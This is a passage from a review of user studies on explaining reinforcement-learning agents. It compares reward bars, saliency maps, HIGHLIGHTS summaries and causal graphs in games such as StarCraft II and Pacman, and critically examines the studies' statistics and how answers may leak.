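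| 3, 4, 7 | An enemy tank was on the map | The two groups with bars did best |

Decision 6 shows that someone can describe the agent better and still predict its action less well. The agent attacked the second quadrant. One person who had seen no explanations predicted this correctly, because the object there had the least health of all the enemies. Someone from the group with both displays reasoned that the agent considers its own health first, then friend or enemy, and attacks enemies with more health. This person wrongly chose the fourth quadrant. Their rule was still more accurate in general, and the rubric awards points for saying that the agent prefers healthier targets and deducts points for saying that it prefers weaker ones.

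Anderson and colleagues attribute the poor results at decisions 6, 9 and 11 to overload. That is plausible, but three decisions are few, and if all four groups had been equally good, "neither" would still have come first and "both" last at about one of the 14. Overload also does not explain decisions 10 and 12, where the group with both displays had the most correct answers. At decision 10 everyone in the bars group was wrong. Some of the people who answered correctly with both displays used the maps to judge how much the agent considered its health and the bars to judge the gain.

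The best evidence that bars help with prediction comes from decisions involving enemy tanks. At decisions 4 and 7, an enemy tank threatened a friend, and the agent attacked something else. Most people expected it to rescue the friend. One participant from the maps group wrote that "you need to save your territory first". The agent attacked a tank only when the tank was the only enemy on the map, as at decision 3. This behavior fits the agent's six reward components, none of which covers damage to enemy tanks. People who had seen the bars were better placed to notice that gap, and one of them wrote that destroying an enemy base would bring more points than destroying a tank.

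The two groups that saw reward bars did best at all three tank decisions. But the advantage was modest. Only 19 people predicted decision 4 correctly, and 68% of them had seen bars. The researchers also grouped the tank decisions together only after seeing the results. Still, the agent's rewards offer an explanation for this pattern, while most of the other changes in which group did best have no such explanation.

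The maps group was the most accurate at five of the 14 decisions, and the groups with bars at five. These changes in which group led are partly noise. With about 30 people in a group, the standard error of each accuracy figure was up to 10 percentage points, so a small lead at one decision means little. Anderson and colleagues argue that averaging the decisions would cancel out real differences. They also concede that it is unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent.

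Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, looking back on this research in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, write that reward bars helped prediction more than saliency maps did, but that the results in every group were highly inconsistent. A stricter reading is that the experiment found no reliable difference in prediction.

Right-or-wrong scoring might have hidden a difference between the four groups, because it gives zero both to someone who picks the agent's close second choice and to someone who expects it to attack a friendly city. Members of the team later rescored the predictions by how much less the agent valued the participant's choice than its own, but the groups still did not differ significantly. The method was more useful in an experiment with 69 people and an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe, which Hamid, Dodge and colleagues reported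 in *Loss in Value*. They compared two versions of an explanation and found noticeable differences at six of 17 predictions with this method, but at only one with right-or-wrong scoring.

### Predicting the explanation, and what the bars cost

The written reasons show that participants who saw reward bars approached the task differently. Many first predicted how the agent would explain its move, then used that to work out the move. They imagined the bars for each object and chose the object with the tallest bars. One participant, for example, picked an object because it would bring the most damage rewards and the most destruction rewards.

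On average, people in the bars group imagined explanations at 3.5 of the 14 decisions, people with both displays at 3.3, and people with only maps at 1.0 (p = .00005). In the group with both, 91% of these imagined explanations involved only the bars. People found it much more natural to think in terms of expected gains and losses than to picture where a map would light up. However, the researchers may have missed some uses of the maps, because a participant who mentions an enemy's size and health could be describing the game or recalling a saliency map.

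The drawback of this approach was that people in the bars group referred to the current state of the game in 9.1 of their 14 reasons, significantly fewer than the 11.6 in the group with neither display, 11.2 with maps and 10.4 with both. The bars were in a separate part of the screen from the game map, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that people may have spent too much of their limited time on them. They did not track eye movements, so this is a guess. If it is right, it would help explain why imagining the bars did not reliably lead to the right answer, since a user who misjudges the enemy's health will also imagine the wrong bars.

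People who saw the reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also reported significantly higher mental demand on the Task Load Index than people who saw only the maps (p = .007). The averages differed by about half a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.54). The researchers left out the group with neither display because they wanted to measure the demand of the explanations, not of the game. Some of the people who saw the bars also saw the maps, so the bars alone may not account for the whole difference.

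Participants who saw both saliency maps and reward bars took longer at every decision than expected from the separate effects of the two displays. The researchers calculated this expected time by adding the extra time taken by the maps group and by the bars group to the average time of the group with neither display. The group with both ran out of time on 17 occasions, against 10 in the other three groups combined. They also felt more time pressure than the same kind of calculation would give (p = .015). Part of the excess arose because they could consult up to four rows of maps, while the maps group had only one.

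### How far the results reach

The difference in the number of maps also complicates the main result. The group with both displays gave the best descriptions, but it is impossible to tell whether that came from combining two types of explanation or from having more maps. The researchers estimated how the extra rows affected reading time, but could not tell how many rows anyone had read.

The groups with bars also had more engineering students, but this probably doesn't explain their better descriptions. Within those groups, engineering students scored no higher than other students, and the correlations between studying engineering and the description score were −0.14 and −0.10.

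Participants with more experience of strategy games tended to give better descriptions in the group with neither display (a correlation of 0.44) and in the maps group (0.31). The correlation was −0.02 in the bars group and −0.19 in the group with both. Perhaps experienced players can infer an agent's strategy from its moves, and the bars gave novices the same information. With about 30 people in each group, these correlations are imprecise, but they suggest that an explanation can matter more to some users than to others.

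The researchers kept the game simple and warn that the results may not hold for larger games. Four actions required 24 bars, each with five possible saliency maps, so the same display could not be used for a game with hundreds of actions. Fourteen decisions, with a time limit on each, may also have been too few for people to learn from the explanations. The participants were students at one university, and most of them had played strategy games.

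Anderson and colleagues conclude that no single type of explanation suits every situation or every person. For situations, their evidence is that the group that predicted best changed from one decision to another, most convincingly in the tank decisions. For people, they cite the wide spread of description scores within every group. The spread shows that some people understood the agent better than others, but not that the low scorers would have done better with a different explanation, because each person saw only one type. The correlations with gaming experience support the claim about people more directly.

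The researchers suggest giving users explanations on demand, so that people can skip them when a decision is easy and get more detail when it is not. They also recommend treating everything on the screen as part of the explanation, because at least half of the people in every group used the state of the game to justify their predictions.

Dodge and colleagues suspected that the agent was part of the problem. It had learned the value of actions but had no model of how the game would unfold, which might make it hard for people to form a coherent picture of it. The team built an agent that predicts future states and searches through them before it acts. In a comparison with 11 people per group, those who saw the new agent's predictions made 48 statements that drew on the explanations, while those who saw no predictions made 20.

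The team then found that people also needed a method for studying an agent. The researchers adapted the US Army's after-action review, in which people say what should happen, watch what does happen and work out why. Participants who followed these steps reported an average of 13.2 problems with an agent, compared with 6.3 among people given the same explanations without the steps. The group using the steps also found more of the agent's real flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

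## Summaries of behaviour and causal explanations, from 2018

Anderson and colleagues chose the 14 decisions their participants saw. Someone studying their own agent has thousands to choose from, and watching it from the beginning is a slow way to find the informative ones. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car that spends an hour stuck in traffic. They propose that a program pick the clips for a policy summary, much as sports scouts pick a player's key moments for a video.

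### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

The program, also called HIGHLIGHTS, looks for states in which the agent's choice makes a large difference. It measures the *importance* of a state as the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values of the available actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose Pacman has three possible moves in each of three states, with these Q-values:

| State | Best move | Second-best move | Worst move | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
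|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 50 | 49 | 47 | 3 | 1 |
| Ghost close behind | 60 | 56 | 5 | 55 | 4 |
| Power pill within reach | 90 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 40 |

A two-clip summary would show the ghost and the power pill. The program would leave out the corridor because every move there leads to about the same score.

The program makes this choice while the agent plays. It keeps a list of the most important states and replaces the least important one whenever a new state is more important. A single state means little without context, so Amir and Amir showed 40 consecutive states per clip: 29 before the important one, the state itself and 10 after. They used five clips from 50 simulated games. After choosing a state, the program ignores the next 50 states so that clips do not overlap.

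The most important states may look alike. Suppose Pacman later meets a ghost in almost the same position as before, and this state has an importance of 50. The basic program would drop the power pill, which scored 45, and show two nearly identical escapes. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar one already in the summary. The new escape scores 50 against the old one's 55, so the summary keeps the old escape and the power pill.

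Subtracting the worst Q-value from the best works only if the worst value is a reliable estimate. Amir and Amir's Pacman had at most four moves, but the Atari version that Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) used in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* has nine joystick actions, several of them interchangeable. Two of their three agents were clearly biased against some actions. A network learns little about actions it rarely tries, so the Q-values of those actions can be arbitrarily low, and a large gap may reflect only a bad estimate.

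Huber and colleagues therefore subtracted the second-best value instead. In the table, this makes the power pill by far the most important state. The ghost state is now only slightly more important than the corridor, because Pacman has two good ways to escape. Interchangeable actions can distort this measure too. If "left" and "up-left" both take Pacman to safety and every other move is fatal, the two best values are equal and the importance is 0.

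Both measures also depend on the agent's own Q-values. If the agent is poorly trained, these values may not reflect the danger of a situation, so the summary may omit the states a person would most want to see.

### Picking the better player

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Pacman agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. They recruited 40 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants watched summaries of two agents, with the score hidden, and chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them 10 cents. Everyone saw three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips and the first clips of the agent's play.

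The odds of a correct choice (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. If people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, odds 2.4 times as high would mean about 78% with HIGHLIGHTS. The first clips were misleading when people compared the strongest agent with the weakest, apparently because the strongest took more risks early in the game.

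In a second experiment with 48 people, both versions of HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also beat the basic version on the hardest comparison, between the agents with 200 and 400 games of training (p = .007), but showed no detectable advantage on the other two. In both experiments, people's confidence was a poor predictor of their accuracy. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realize how much it leaves out.

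Recognizing the better player is easier than knowing what it prefers. A viewer may choose an agent because it catches more ghosts, without knowing whether it would leave a row of pellets to chase one. Separate summaries are also of limited use for comparing agents, because they may show different situations. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) therefore builds summaries from states in which two agents disagree. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes summaries as unsuitable for agents whose input is not visual, such as personal assistants.

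### Demonstrations that teach reward weights

HIGHLIGHTS selects states by how much they matter to the agent, while other researchers select them by how much a viewer would learn. An *inverse reinforcement learning* algorithm works back from behaviour to the reward function that would produce it, much as someone who sees a person walk around a puddle infers that the person dislikes getting wet.

Huang, Held and colleagues (2019) simulated a viewer and selected demonstrations that would help this viewer work out the agent's objectives. According to Huber and colleagues, people in this experiment and a similar one by Lage and colleagues predicted an agent's actions better when the simulated viewer's reasoning was closer to their own. But people may reason differently in different contexts, so one simulated viewer may not suit every task.

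Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also took into account what the viewer expects after each demonstration. In one of their tasks, a delivery robot loses 3 points for crossing mud and 1 for every move. First the robot takes two extra moves to avoid mud. The viewer learns that crossing mud is at least as bad as two moves, but not how much worse. A useful next demonstration surprises the viewer. On a map where avoiding the mud would take four extra moves, the robot drives straight through, so the penalty for mud must be between that of two and four moves.

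To find such demonstrations, the program samples reward weights that the viewer might still consider possible and works out the route that each set predicts. It then picks the demonstration that would narrow the possibilities most, updates its model of the viewer and repeats the process. The researchers tested it against their earlier method, which did not model the viewer's expectations. That method compared the robot's route only with routes that began with one different move and then followed the robot's usual policy.

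The experiment had 216 participants, who knew what the robot gained or lost points for but not how many. In each of three tasks they watched five or seven demonstrations, then predicted the robot's whole route on six new maps. The researchers rated a map as hard if few of the weights a viewer might still believe in would produce the correct route. The rating worked well, as people predicted 86% of routes correctly on easy maps, 71% on medium ones and 40% on hard ones.

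| Demonstrations | Easy maps | Hard maps |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen with the viewer's expectations in mind | 83% | 44% |
| Chosen by the earlier method | 90% | 37% |

Both differences were significant (p = .002 and p = .048), but the two methods did not differ detectably in overall accuracy. An experiment with only easy maps would have favoured the earlier method, and one with only hard maps would have favoured the new one. The new demonstrations also took more mental effort (p = .03), perhaps because people had to revise their beliefs each time the robot surprised them.

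These demonstrations show how much of one reward the agent gives up for another, which HIGHLIGHTS clips may leave out. But the robots followed the best policy for their reward weights, so anyone who knew the weights could in principle predict every route. Trained neural networks are less dependable. For example, Anderson and colleagues' tank came to value its own destruction.

### Adding saliency maps to the clips

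Huber and colleagues tested whether people understand an agent better when they see what it attends to as well as what it does. They trained three Pacman agents with different reward functions. One used the game's normal score, one earned points only for power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

They made the saliency maps with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which traces the Q-value of the chosen action back through the network and assigns each unit a share based on its contribution. In the layers that process the image, their version followed only the largest contributor at each step, so the maps marked a small area in green instead of most of the maze.

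The 133 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, each saw one of four types of summary. The clips came either from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or from random points in the agent's play, and either had maps on top or did not. Every summary had five clips, each showing the selected state and the 10 states on either side. Participants had two tasks:

- For each agent, they described its strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it, from a list of six. They gained points for objects linked to the agent's goal or its main source of information, and lost points for others.
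- They chose the better player from each pair of agents, as in Amir and Amir's experiments.

| Summary | Average score for selecting objects | Correct choices of the better player |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random clips with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips made the larger difference. Without maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved both object selection (p = .008) and the choice of the better player (p = .014). With maps, it improved object selection (p = .00003), but its lead in choosing the better player was not significant (p = .18).

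Adding maps produced no significant improvement in either task. The improvement came closest to significance when people chose between agents after seeing random clips (p = .062) and when they described strategies after seeing HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (p = .088). On the object question, people who saw random clips scored about half as much if they also saw maps. The maps may have misled some viewers, but the researchers tested only for improvement, so they give no p-value for this drop.

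The written answers suggest that the two formats convey different parts of a mental model. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips more often identified the agent's goal, such as eating power pills. People who saw maps more often noticed that the agent paid attention mainly to the area around Pacman. This was true of all three agents, so it could not help anyone tell which one was seeking power pills.

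The maps were also hard to use. They kept changing as the video played, and fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers about strategy mentioned them. In pilot tests, some people took attention spread across the maze as a sign of a good agent, but it meant the agent had not learned what was important. Among the 17 participants in this task who had studied or researched AI, those with maps chose the better player more often than those without, but each group had only four or five of these participants.

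Huber and colleagues also tested the maps by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards. The maps responded too little to changes in the last layers, which calculate the Q-values for each action. A map for moving left could therefore look much like a map for moving right. This shows why these maps did little to explain choices, but a method that distinguishes between actions might do better. Septon and colleagues later combined HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars instead of maps, using still images.

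### Following an action to its reward

Clips show what an agent does and saliency maps show what it attends to, but a viewer still has to work out how an action leads to reward. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) tried to show this link with a graph of causes and effects. They used a reduced version of StarCraft II with four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train a unit and attack. They described the game with nine variables, including the number of workers, depots, barracks and army units, and the enemy units and buildings destroyed.

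The researchers drew the arrows between variables by hand and attached an action to each arrow. For example, depots and barracks affect the size of the army only when the agent trains units. While the agent learned to play, a regression model estimated the size of each effect from the agent's experience. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes the result as a separate causal model for each action.

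To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward: more depots allow a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. For longer chains, it reports only the beginning and the end. A user can also ask why the agent did not build barracks. The program then works out when barracks would have been the right choice and reports how those conditions differ from the current state. In the researchers' example, the agent has one depot and would need three. The program answers that the agent chose a depot because having more depots would help it destroy more units and buildings.

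The experiment had 120 participants in four equal groups. Everyone watched five clips of the agent's play. Three of the groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions about each clip, and received answers as text with part of a graph. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, earning 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
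|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Which variable the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanation (p = .006) or the simpler explanation (p = .034). The group without explanations scored little better than the 8 points someone would get by always answering "I don't know". The causal group's advantage remained when "I don't know" scored no points. The group given the more detailed version did not differ significantly from any other group.

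In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, neither saliency maps nor reward bars reliably improved action prediction, so Madumal and colleagues' result is encouraging. However, the two experiments used different games and questions, and neither compared causal explanations with reward bars. Half of Madumal and colleagues' prediction questions also involved a causal chain that participants had already seen, and participants did slightly worse on the other half, which required them to combine chains.

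People rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the simpler ones, but did not rate them significantly higher for helping them understand the agent. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between groups either.

The graph is seriously limited as a way to learn an agent's preferences, because it describes how the game works and the agent does not use it to choose actions. In the example, the chains for building a depot and for building barracks both end with destroyed units and destroyed buildings. A user learns how each action can lead to both outcomes, but not which one the agent would choose if it could have only one. Reward bars show this directly.

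### CausalXRL and expert players

Drawing the graph by hand is also impractical for a complex game. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, add that arrows tied to actions can become trivial when a player controls many units. If a unit can only attack, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base shows people only what they could see by watching.

Their method learns the arrows from recorded games, but experts still choose the variables. They tested it on MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two players gather resources, produce units and try to destroy each other. The variables were mostly counts, such as the number of enemy barracks. A statistical model estimates how a change in each variable affects each of the others when the rest stay the same. The program draws an arrow only if the middle 95% of its estimates are all positive or all negative. One graph covers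 all the recorded games, and a local version gives the strength of each effect in a single state.

Zhang and colleagues then recruited eight people with more than seven years' experience of strategy games. The participants watched a clip, wrote down the causal links they noticed and compared their list with the learned graph. Few other tasks in this field require people to write down part of their mental model before they see the explanation. But the researchers did not report how closely the lists matched the graph, so it is unclear whether the graph corrected anyone's mistakes.

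Next, the participants answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen in the game. All eight answered correctly with the local graph. Four of the eight did so without it, when they could look through earlier states and see scores for how much each feature influenced the agent. Every participant answered under both conditions, so four people were wrong without the graph and right with it. If the graph made no difference, there would be about a one in 16 chance that all four differed in that direction. One sample question asked which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units, the strongest fighters, and a person with the graph could answer it largely by following an arrow. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory.

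Even these experienced players needed help with the graphs. One was puzzled that Heavy units and Ranged units, which attack from a distance, each seemed to reduce the number of the other. The experimenter had to explain that the two compete for the same resources.

The arrows shown also depend on how strict the program's threshold is. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 90% to 95%, the arrow from the enemy's barracks to its Heavy units disappeared, although only barracks can produce them. At 99%, the two arrows that had puzzled the player also disappeared. A user who takes a missing arrow to mean there is no effect could therefore misunderstand the game.

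## Ranking an agent's preferences in a driving game and in Pacman, 2022

Clips and causal graphs leave people to work out which reward an agent prioritizes. In 2022, Septon and colleagues trained agents with different reward functions in a driving game and in Pacman, and showed participants a summary of each agent. They then asked participants which of two reward components, such as normal pills or power pills, the agent prioritized, or whether it gave both equal priority.

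Action prediction tests knowledge of an agent's preferences only indirectly. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, one person predicted a move correctly from a rule that was wrong in general. Preference ranking tests this knowledge directly, though someone who guesses blindly among the three answers is right a third of the time. Researchers also have to know the true order of each agent's preferences, which is harder to establish than the move an agent made.

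### Seven agents and their priorities

The driving game simulates a four-lane highway with 30 other cars. It has no goal to reach, so no single way of driving is best, as Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. Researchers can therefore train agents that drive differently but all sensibly. Septon and colleagues trained four, each for 2,000 drives of up to 80 steps:

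| Driving agent | Changing lanes | Speed | Right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Every agent lost 3 points if it crashed, and the crash ended the drive, so it could not earn any more. The reward bars showed the three types of points in the table, with no separate bar for crashes.

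In Pacman, the agents earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill, and 20, 40, 80 and 160 for the blue ghosts that Pacman can eat in a row after a power pill. Dying cost 10 points. The researchers multiplied these points by different weights to produce three agents:

| Pacman agent | Normal pill | Power pill | First blue ghost | Dying | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Pill | 1 × 1 | 1 × 5 | 1 × 20 | 1 × −10 | Normal pills, power pills, blue ghosts |
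| Power Pill | 0.01 × 1 | 1 × 5 | 0.01 × 20 | 0.01 × −10 | Power pills, then the other two equally |
| Blue Ghost | 0.1 × 1 | 0.1 × 5 | 10 × 20 | 0.01 × −10 | Blue ghosts, normal pills, power pills |

The last column does not follow from the others. The Normal Pill agent received at least 20 times as much reward for a blue ghost as for a normal pill, yet it concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them, as in the example of the cleaning robot in the room with 100 crumbs. Before the experiment, the researchers watched each Pacman agent's Q-values and actions over several full games to find out what it preferred.

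This check is sensible but informal. The researchers give no rule for how close two preferences must be to count as equal, although "both the same" is the correct answer to one of the questions about the Power Pill agent. They list the driving agents' priorities in order of reward value and mention no similar check. Amitai and colleagues, who reused three of the four driving reward settings, describe the task as characterizing the agent's reward function. If a driving agent learned a preference that differed from the order of its rewards, a participant who read its behavior correctly would have lost points.

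### Four ways to show an agent

Septon and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups:

| | Randomly sampled states | States chosen by HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Without reward bars | Videos | Videos |
| With reward bars | Still images and bars | Still images and bars |

For the random groups, a program drew states from recordings of the agent, so states that the agent often encountered were more likely to appear. The researchers made 10 random summaries for the driving game and five for Pacman, so that one unusual draw would not decide the result. Each summary contained eight states in the driving game and five in Pacman.

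The videos showed each chosen state along with the 10 states before it and the 10 after it. Participants given bar charts saw only the chosen state, because a bar chart takes time to read and changes from one state to the next. In the driving game, the chart covered all five possible moves, with 15 bars in total. In Pacman, it covered only the move the agent chose, because the effect of the diagonal joystick moves depends on the situation.

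Before the task, participants learned the rules of the game and read a simple account of Q-values. It explained that the agent predicts its future score, that the score has several components, and that agents may weight these components differently. Participants had to pass a quiz to continue, so even the groups without bars knew what to look for. In the Pacman experiment, the instructions for people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos also included an example of inferring from a clip that an agent was interested in power pills.

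The researchers recruited 164 people for each game through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. This left 127 people in the driving experiment (23% excluded) and 159 in the Pacman experiment (3% excluded), or about 32 and 40 per group. The researchers do not report how many people they excluded from each group, and uneven exclusions could have made the driving groups less comparable.

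### Where the bars and HIGHLIGHTS helped

Each participant's score was the share of comparisons they got right. To compare two groups, the researchers used the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks both groups' scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher.

| Comparison | Driving game | Pacman |
|---|---|---|
| Bars and random states vs random videos | p = .014 | p < .001 |
| Bars and random states vs HIGHLIGHTS videos | p = .017 | p < .001 |
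| Bars and HIGHLIGHTS states vs random videos | p = .014 | p < .001 |
| Bars and HIGHLIGHTS states vs HIGHLIGHTS videos | p = .018 | p < .001 |
| HIGHLIGHTS videos vs random videos | No significant difference | p = .002 |
| HIGHLIGHTS states vs random states, both with bars | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Reward bars improved the rankings in both games. Even bars for ordinary moments led to better answers than HIGHLIGHTS videos, which show the agent's most important moments. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and only people who had no bars. One participant inferred the Power Pill agent's preference from seeing that "the pacman would go for a power pill, eat it and turn around".

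The researchers had expected the combination of HIGHLIGHTS and bars to work best. It beat both types of video, but there was no detectable difference between it and bars with random states.

The evidence for the bars is stronger in Pacman than in the driving game. In most of the tests, the researchers checked for a difference only in the direction they predicted, which halves the p-value. Four groups also allow six comparisons, and each extra comparison makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. The paper mentions no correction for this. A common and strict correction divides the .05 threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives .008. All the significant Pacman results would still pass, but none of the driving results would. The four driving comparisons all point the same way, but they share groups, so they are not independent confirmations.

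People's own ratings did not reflect these gains. In the driving game, confidence and satisfaction were similar in all four groups. In Pacman, average satisfaction was 4.93 out of 7 among people who watched random videos and between 5.34 and 5.39 in the other three groups. People who saw bars ranked the preferences better than viewers of HIGHLIGHTS videos but were not more satisfied.

### When two preferences are close

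Septon and colleagues argue that the combination helped when an agent's preferences were close together. In one of their examples, the Fast and Furious agent earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes. In the other, the Blue Ghost agent had similar Q-values for blue ghosts and normal pills, and the study tested whether people could tell that it put blue ghosts first. The 95% confidence interval beside each success rate is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

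| Group | Fast and Furious | Blue Ghost agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bars and HIGHLIGHTS states | 0.55 (0.41 to 0.69) | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) |
| Bars and random states | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.54) | 0.20 |
| HIGHLIGHTS videos | 0.26 (0.10 to 0.42) | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.50) |
| Random videos | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.33) | 0.12 (0 to 0.23) |

The table omits the interval for the Blue Ghost agent with bars and random states because the paper's figure, 0.17 to 0.46, is probably a copying error. It is identical to the interval in the row above and is not centred on the rate of 0.20. With about 40 people, the interval would be roughly 0.08 to 0.32.

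For Fast and Furious, the benefit of the bars is fairly clear. Adding them to HIGHLIGHTS states raised the success rate by 0.29, and the published intervals imply a true gain of between about 0.08 and 0.50. The benefit of adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars is not clear. The success rate was 0.55 with both and 0.44 with the bars alone, a difference of 0.11, but the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.06 to 0.28, so there may be a sizeable benefit or none.

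For the Blue Ghost agent, by contrast, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS states did about equally well with and without bars (0.31 and 0.30). Every group's rate was also below the one-third expected from guessing. People may have judged the agent by what it ate most often. Pacman eats many normal pills on the way to anything else and has to eat a power pill before it can hunt ghosts, so a ghost hunter can look much like a pill eater.

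A chart could correct that impression by showing how much of the expected reward came from ghosts, but this agent's Q-values for ghosts and normal pills were surprisingly close, given that the weights made even the first ghost worth 2,000 times as much as a normal pill. The paper does not explain why. The agent may have seldom expected to catch a ghost, or the training software may have rescaled the rewards. A participant who saw two bars of similar height might reasonably have answered "both the same", which counted as wrong.

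The researchers selected these examples after seeing the results. Dazed and Confused also had rewards of 8 and 5 for its top two components, but the researchers report no separate figures for it. The examples suggest a hypothesis for a larger experiment, but they are weak evidence that combining the two explanations helps with close preferences.

### Still images and videos

Every still image had bars and no video did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the bars from the effect of showing still images instead of videos.

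The bias could go either way. Videos show what happens before and after a decision, which should help people infer a preference, so the bars may have been even more useful than the results suggest. But a still image is easier to study, as the trouble people had with Huber and colleagues' moving saliency maps suggests. Septon and colleagues chose still images for this reason, and in the 2023 conference version of their paper they recommend them for future combinations of local and global explanations.

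That recommendation rests on a comparison between two experiments, one with saliency maps on videos and the other with bars on still images. The bars may have done better because of the type of explanation rather than the use of still images. Huber (2024), in the dissertation *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise concludes from three user studies that interactive presentation was more effective than videos, but those studies also used different explanations.

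Using still images also weakened the test of HIGHLIGHTS, because people who were shown reward bars did not see what happened around the chosen moment. A still of Pacman beside a power pill doesn't show whether Pacman then chases the ghosts or goes back to the pills. The experiment therefore shows that HIGHLIGHTS did little to help choose which charts to display, but it doesn't show that HIGHLIGHTS videos add nothing to reward bars.

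### Does the chart give away the answer?

A more serious objection is that participants could answer the question from the chart without knowing much about how the agent played. They had to say which reward the agent cared about more, and the chart showed how much of each reward the agent expected. One participant did this for a Pacman agent, writing that "Eating ghosts was a minor section on the graph".

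Septon and colleagues concede that reward decomposition "may have been too suited for our experimental task", which they softened to "particularly suited" in the 2023 version. They offer this as a reason why HIGHLIGHTS contributed so little, but it also limits what their result shows about the bars. A display that helps people identify an agent's reward preferences may not help them predict its next move or decide when to trust it.

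In Pacman, the chart and the answer key came partly from the same numbers, because the researchers used the Q-values to help decide what each agent preferred. If those values were wrong, as they can be when heads learn separately, the chart and the key could be wrong in the same way. The researchers also watched what the agents did, which should have exposed a large error.

The Pacman chart may also have been easier to read. It showed bars for only one move, so people could just look for the tallest, though they could not tell whether that component affected the choice between moves. The driving charts covered all five moves, so people could in principle see which component made the difference, but they had to read 15 bars.

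Researchers who test explanations of other AI systems have tried to prevent this type of shortcut. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes experiments that keep the explained cases apart from the test cases "so explanations do not give away the answers". *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a correction for explanations written in words. A program tries to guess the system's answer from the explanation alone, and if it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers measure how much leaking and non-leaking explanations each help, then average the two figures. If 80 of 100 explanations leak and improve accuracy by 40 points, and the other 20 improve it by 5, the ordinary average is 33 points and the adjusted average is 22.5.

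Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* how far a leak can distort a comparison. They had language models, in place of human users, predict the output of programs that sort texts into classes. When they replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", an explanation that only named the class scored higher than every other explanation of its type. They recommend including a baseline like this in such tests. The equivalent in the driving game would be a sentence saying that the agent puts speed first and lane changes second. People who read it would probably score close to 100% without learning anything about how the agent drives.

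Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that the problem affects most tests of this type. When users must pick an agent's goal from a list, an explanation that fully describes the goal would "defeat the purpose of the metric". When users must predict the next action, the explanation can't include that action, even though some explanations naturally would. Each test therefore penalizes or excludes some explanations and favours others.

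There are two good replies to this criticism of the reward bars. First, *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* points out that leaking an answer does not make an explanation bad. A buyer who wants to know whether a car puts speed before lane discipline is well served by a chart that makes this plain. Second, the charts evidently did not make it plain to everyone. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), by a team that included Huber, reports that people with reward bars scored about 60% of the maximum. Each chart describes only one state, so participants had to combine five or eight charts that might disagree, and in the driving game they also had to compare moves.

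The same team reports about 50% for its own explanations, which are altered game images that would have changed the agent's action, and 37% for Huber and colleagues' saliency maps. The bars scored higher, but the scores don't show which explanation is best because the tasks differed. People who saw the images or maps picked important objects from a list, while people who saw the bars ranked pairs of rewards. *GANterfactual-RL* also notes that developers have to design the agent and its reward function for the bars, whereas altered images work for an already trained agent.

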